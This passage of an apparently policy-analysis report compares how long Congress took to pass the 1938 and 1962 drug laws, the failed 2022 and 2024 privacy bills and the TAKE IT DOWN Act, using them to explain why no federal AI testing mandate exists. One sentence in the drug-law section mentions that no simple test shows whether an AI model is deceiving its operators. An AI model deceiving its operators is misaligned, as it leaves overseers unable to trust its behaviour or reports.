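Nearly every state already had a law against publishing such images, and 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. The act has no preemption clause, so those laws continue to apply, according to NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general. Leaving them in place was an easy choice because most of them punish the person who posts an image, so platforms had little to gain from displacing them. State frontier AI laws put duties on developers, who therefore have a much stronger reason to ask for a single national rule.

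Congress saw a need for a new law despite the existing ones. It had given victims a right to sue in 2022, but supporters of the new law pointed out that lawsuits were slow and expensive and that victims still struggled to get images removed. Members were willing to add to existing law once someone showed them a specific gap.

### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

The federal privacy bills come closest to isolating preemption's effect on a bill's chances of passing. They would have set national rules for how companies collect and use personal data and displaced much of state privacy law. The same House and Senate committees were responsible for them as for most AI testing bills, but the privacy bills failed before Trump returned to office, and hardly anyone was arguing about catastrophic AI risk when the first one stalled.

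The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2 in July 2022. Both votes against it came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a California Democrat, objected that the bill did not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and she never brought it to a floor vote. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell thought its enforcement was too weak.

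Cantwell wrote the next version herself, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would again have displaced state laws, but it gave people a stronger right to sue companies. So Cantwell was willing to accept preemption in return for a federal law she considered strong enough, and she set much the same condition in the AI talks of 2026.

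The bill lost Republican support because it included a right to sue, which Cruz and House Republican leaders opposed. In June 2024 the sponsors removed sections on civil rights and algorithms to make the bill more acceptable to Republicans, and civil rights groups turned against it. The House committee cancelled its markup on 27 June, just before it was due to start. Each concession to one side lost the bill support on the other. Advocates of AI testing had the same problem when they offered preemption in exchange for a testing requirement.

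The two sides also disagreed about lawsuits, so the failure of these bills can't be attributed to preemption alone. But their failure shows that a popular technology bill can fail over its terms even when the president doesn't oppose it. Biden had repeatedly asked Congress for privacy legislation, and in 2022 his party controlled both chambers.

The 2022 bill contained a kind of evaluation mandate. It would have required large companies to assess algorithms that might seriously harm people, for instance by discriminating in housing or employment, and to send the results to the Federal Trade Commission. The committee approved the bill 53 to 2 with that clause included. Members of both parties could accept compulsory assessments of software when they saw them as consumer protection, although the sponsors later cut the algorithm section from the 2024 bill.

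### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. That autumn the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had checked the flavour and appearance but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because they were mislabelled, since the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it had none.

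A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. Franklin Roosevelt's administration had drafted it, and Democrats had large majorities in both chambers. But medicine makers fought it, as did newspapers that depended on their advertising. In 1936 it nearly passed, but failed because the two chambers disagreed over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police drug advertisements. After the deaths, Congress passed the bill in about eight months, and Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938.

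The disaster changed the bill's contents as well as its chances of passing. Earlier versions had not required companies to prove a drug safe before selling it, and Congress added that requirement only after people had died. A company had to submit evidence of safety to the FDA and could start selling after 60 days unless officials objected. Romney's S. 5616 proposed a similar process for AI models, with a review of up to 90 days.

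The 1962 amendments began as a campaign against high drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, opened Senate hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced his bill in April 1961. The bill was in serious trouble by July 1962, when Americans learned that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. The sedative, sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

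John F. Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October, less than three months later. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Thalidomide was an odd argument for requiring proof that drugs worked, since its problem was safety and the existing safety rule had mostly protected Americans. Kefauver still got his rule on effectiveness, but not the changes to drug patents he had wanted in order to lower prices.

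Before both laws passed, an organised industry resisted new duties and officials lacked some of the powers they needed, as with AI. State law was not a serious obstacle, and in 1962 Congress expressly preserved state laws that did not directly conflict with the new amendments.

Drugs were also easier to regulate than AI. The FDA already had inspectors and scientists. A simple animal test would have shown that Massengill's solvent was toxic, but no equally simple test shows whether a model is deceiving its operators. Investigators could trace the Elixir deaths to one product and one test that had not been run.

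### Whether three years is a long wait

The table compares how long each proposal was pending. For the drug laws, that time starts when the bill that eventually led to the law was introduced, even though the bill's contents changed before it passed.

| Proposal | First bill | Disaster | Wait before the disaster | From disaster to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | June 1933 | Autumn 1937 | A little over 4 years | About 8 months |
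| 1962 amendments | April 1961 | July 1962, when the thalidomide story broke in the US | 15 months | Less than 3 months |
| AI testing, counted from S. 3312 | November 2023 | None comparable | 3 years so far | No law |
| AI testing, counted from S. 5616 | December 2024 | None comparable | Almost 2 years so far | No law |

Three years without an AI mandate is not unusual compared with how long Congress took to pass major drug laws. Drug reformers in the 1930s waited longer, even with a sympathetic president and much larger majorities in Congress. Earlier campaigners took more than 25 years and over 100 bills to win the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act.

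But the drug laws are in the table because they passed, so they don't show that a disaster is all an AI mandate needs. A fair sample would include every serious proposal for compulsory testing, and many of those probably failed and were forgotten. Proposals can also keep failing for decades. The Federal Trade Commission first asked Congress for a general online privacy law in 2000, and the most promising privacy bills still failed more than 20 years later.

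A disaster doesn't guarantee a law either. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers reached the Senate floor but won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

### The six explanations and the four cases

In the table, "supported" means a case turned out as the explanation predicts, "weakened" means it did not, and "untouched" means the case provides little evidence either way. The marks can't be added up into a score because some rest on much better evidence than others. For instance, the record of cuts to California's bill is stronger evidence of industry influence than Meta's support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

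| Explanation | State frontier laws | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Privacy bills | Drug laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's structure | Weakened: states without a filibuster also stopped short of outside testing | Weakened: it passed under the same rules | Supported: a bill approved 53–2 in committee never reached the floor | Supported: a dispute over which agency should police advertising helped delay the 1938 law |
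| White House opposition | Weakened: strict versions also failed under Democratic governors | Supported: White House help won it House floor time | Weakened: both failed under a president who wanted a privacy law | Weakened: the 1933 bill stalled although Roosevelt's administration had drafted it |
| The tie to preemption | Weakened: two states dropped audits with no such trade at stake | Supported: it passed without displacing state laws | Supported: California's objections helped stop the 2022 bill | Untouched: neither law depended on displacing state laws |
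| Industry money | Supported: lawmakers cut audits and fines after industry objections | Supported: major platforms backed the bill that passed | Untouched: many companies wanted a national law but disliked the right to sue | Supported: drug makers resisted both bills, which passed only after disasters |
| A weak coalition | Untouched: Democrats could pass the laws without allies on the right | Supported: left and right agreed on one harm and one remedy | Supported: changes made for Republicans drove away civil rights groups | Untouched: public alarm mattered more than any alliance of left and right |
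| No mandate needed | Weakened: New York lawmakers found voluntary disclosure insufficient | Weakened: Congress acted although most states already had laws | Untouched: the main dispute was over terms, not whether to legislate | Supported: Congress required proof of safety only after deaths exposed the gap |
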